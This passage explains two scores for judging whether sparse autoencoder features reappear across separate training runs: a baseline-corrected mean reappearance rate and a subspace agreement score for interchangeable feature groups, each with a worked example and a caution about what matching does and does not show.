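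Random directions are too weak a baseline for the mean rate. Li trained some SAEs on artificial states with the same average and covariance as the real ones but no other structure. The share b of real features that have a match in such an SAE shows how much agreement the general shape of the states can produce. If o is the mean reappearance rate, the corrected score is

(o − b) / (1 − b).

With o = 0.75 and b = 0.15, for example, this is 0.71. Readers also need the matching rule, the threshold and the spread of the rates, because a mean of 0.75 can come from a dictionary in which every feature is fairly reliable or one in which a quarter of the features never reappear.

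For a group of features that may be interchangeable, subspace agreement is more suitable. It extends the idea of credit for similar features from single substitutes to whole combinations. Take the r main directions of the group in one SAE. Let w be the share of that group's squared length that they capture, and c the share they capture for the corresponding group in another SAE. With d dimensions in total, the score is

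(c − r/d) / (w − r/d).

If 200 of 768 directions capture 80% of their own group and 75% of the other, the score is 0.91. A score near 1 combined with low reappearance rates means the SAEs' features cover the same region but divide it differently. In that case, a researcher can make claims about the region but should not name its individual features.

Neither score shows that matching features do the same thing in the model. If a researcher claims that removing a feature stops a behaviour, the best check is to remove its match from a separately trained SAE and see whether that also stops the behaviour.
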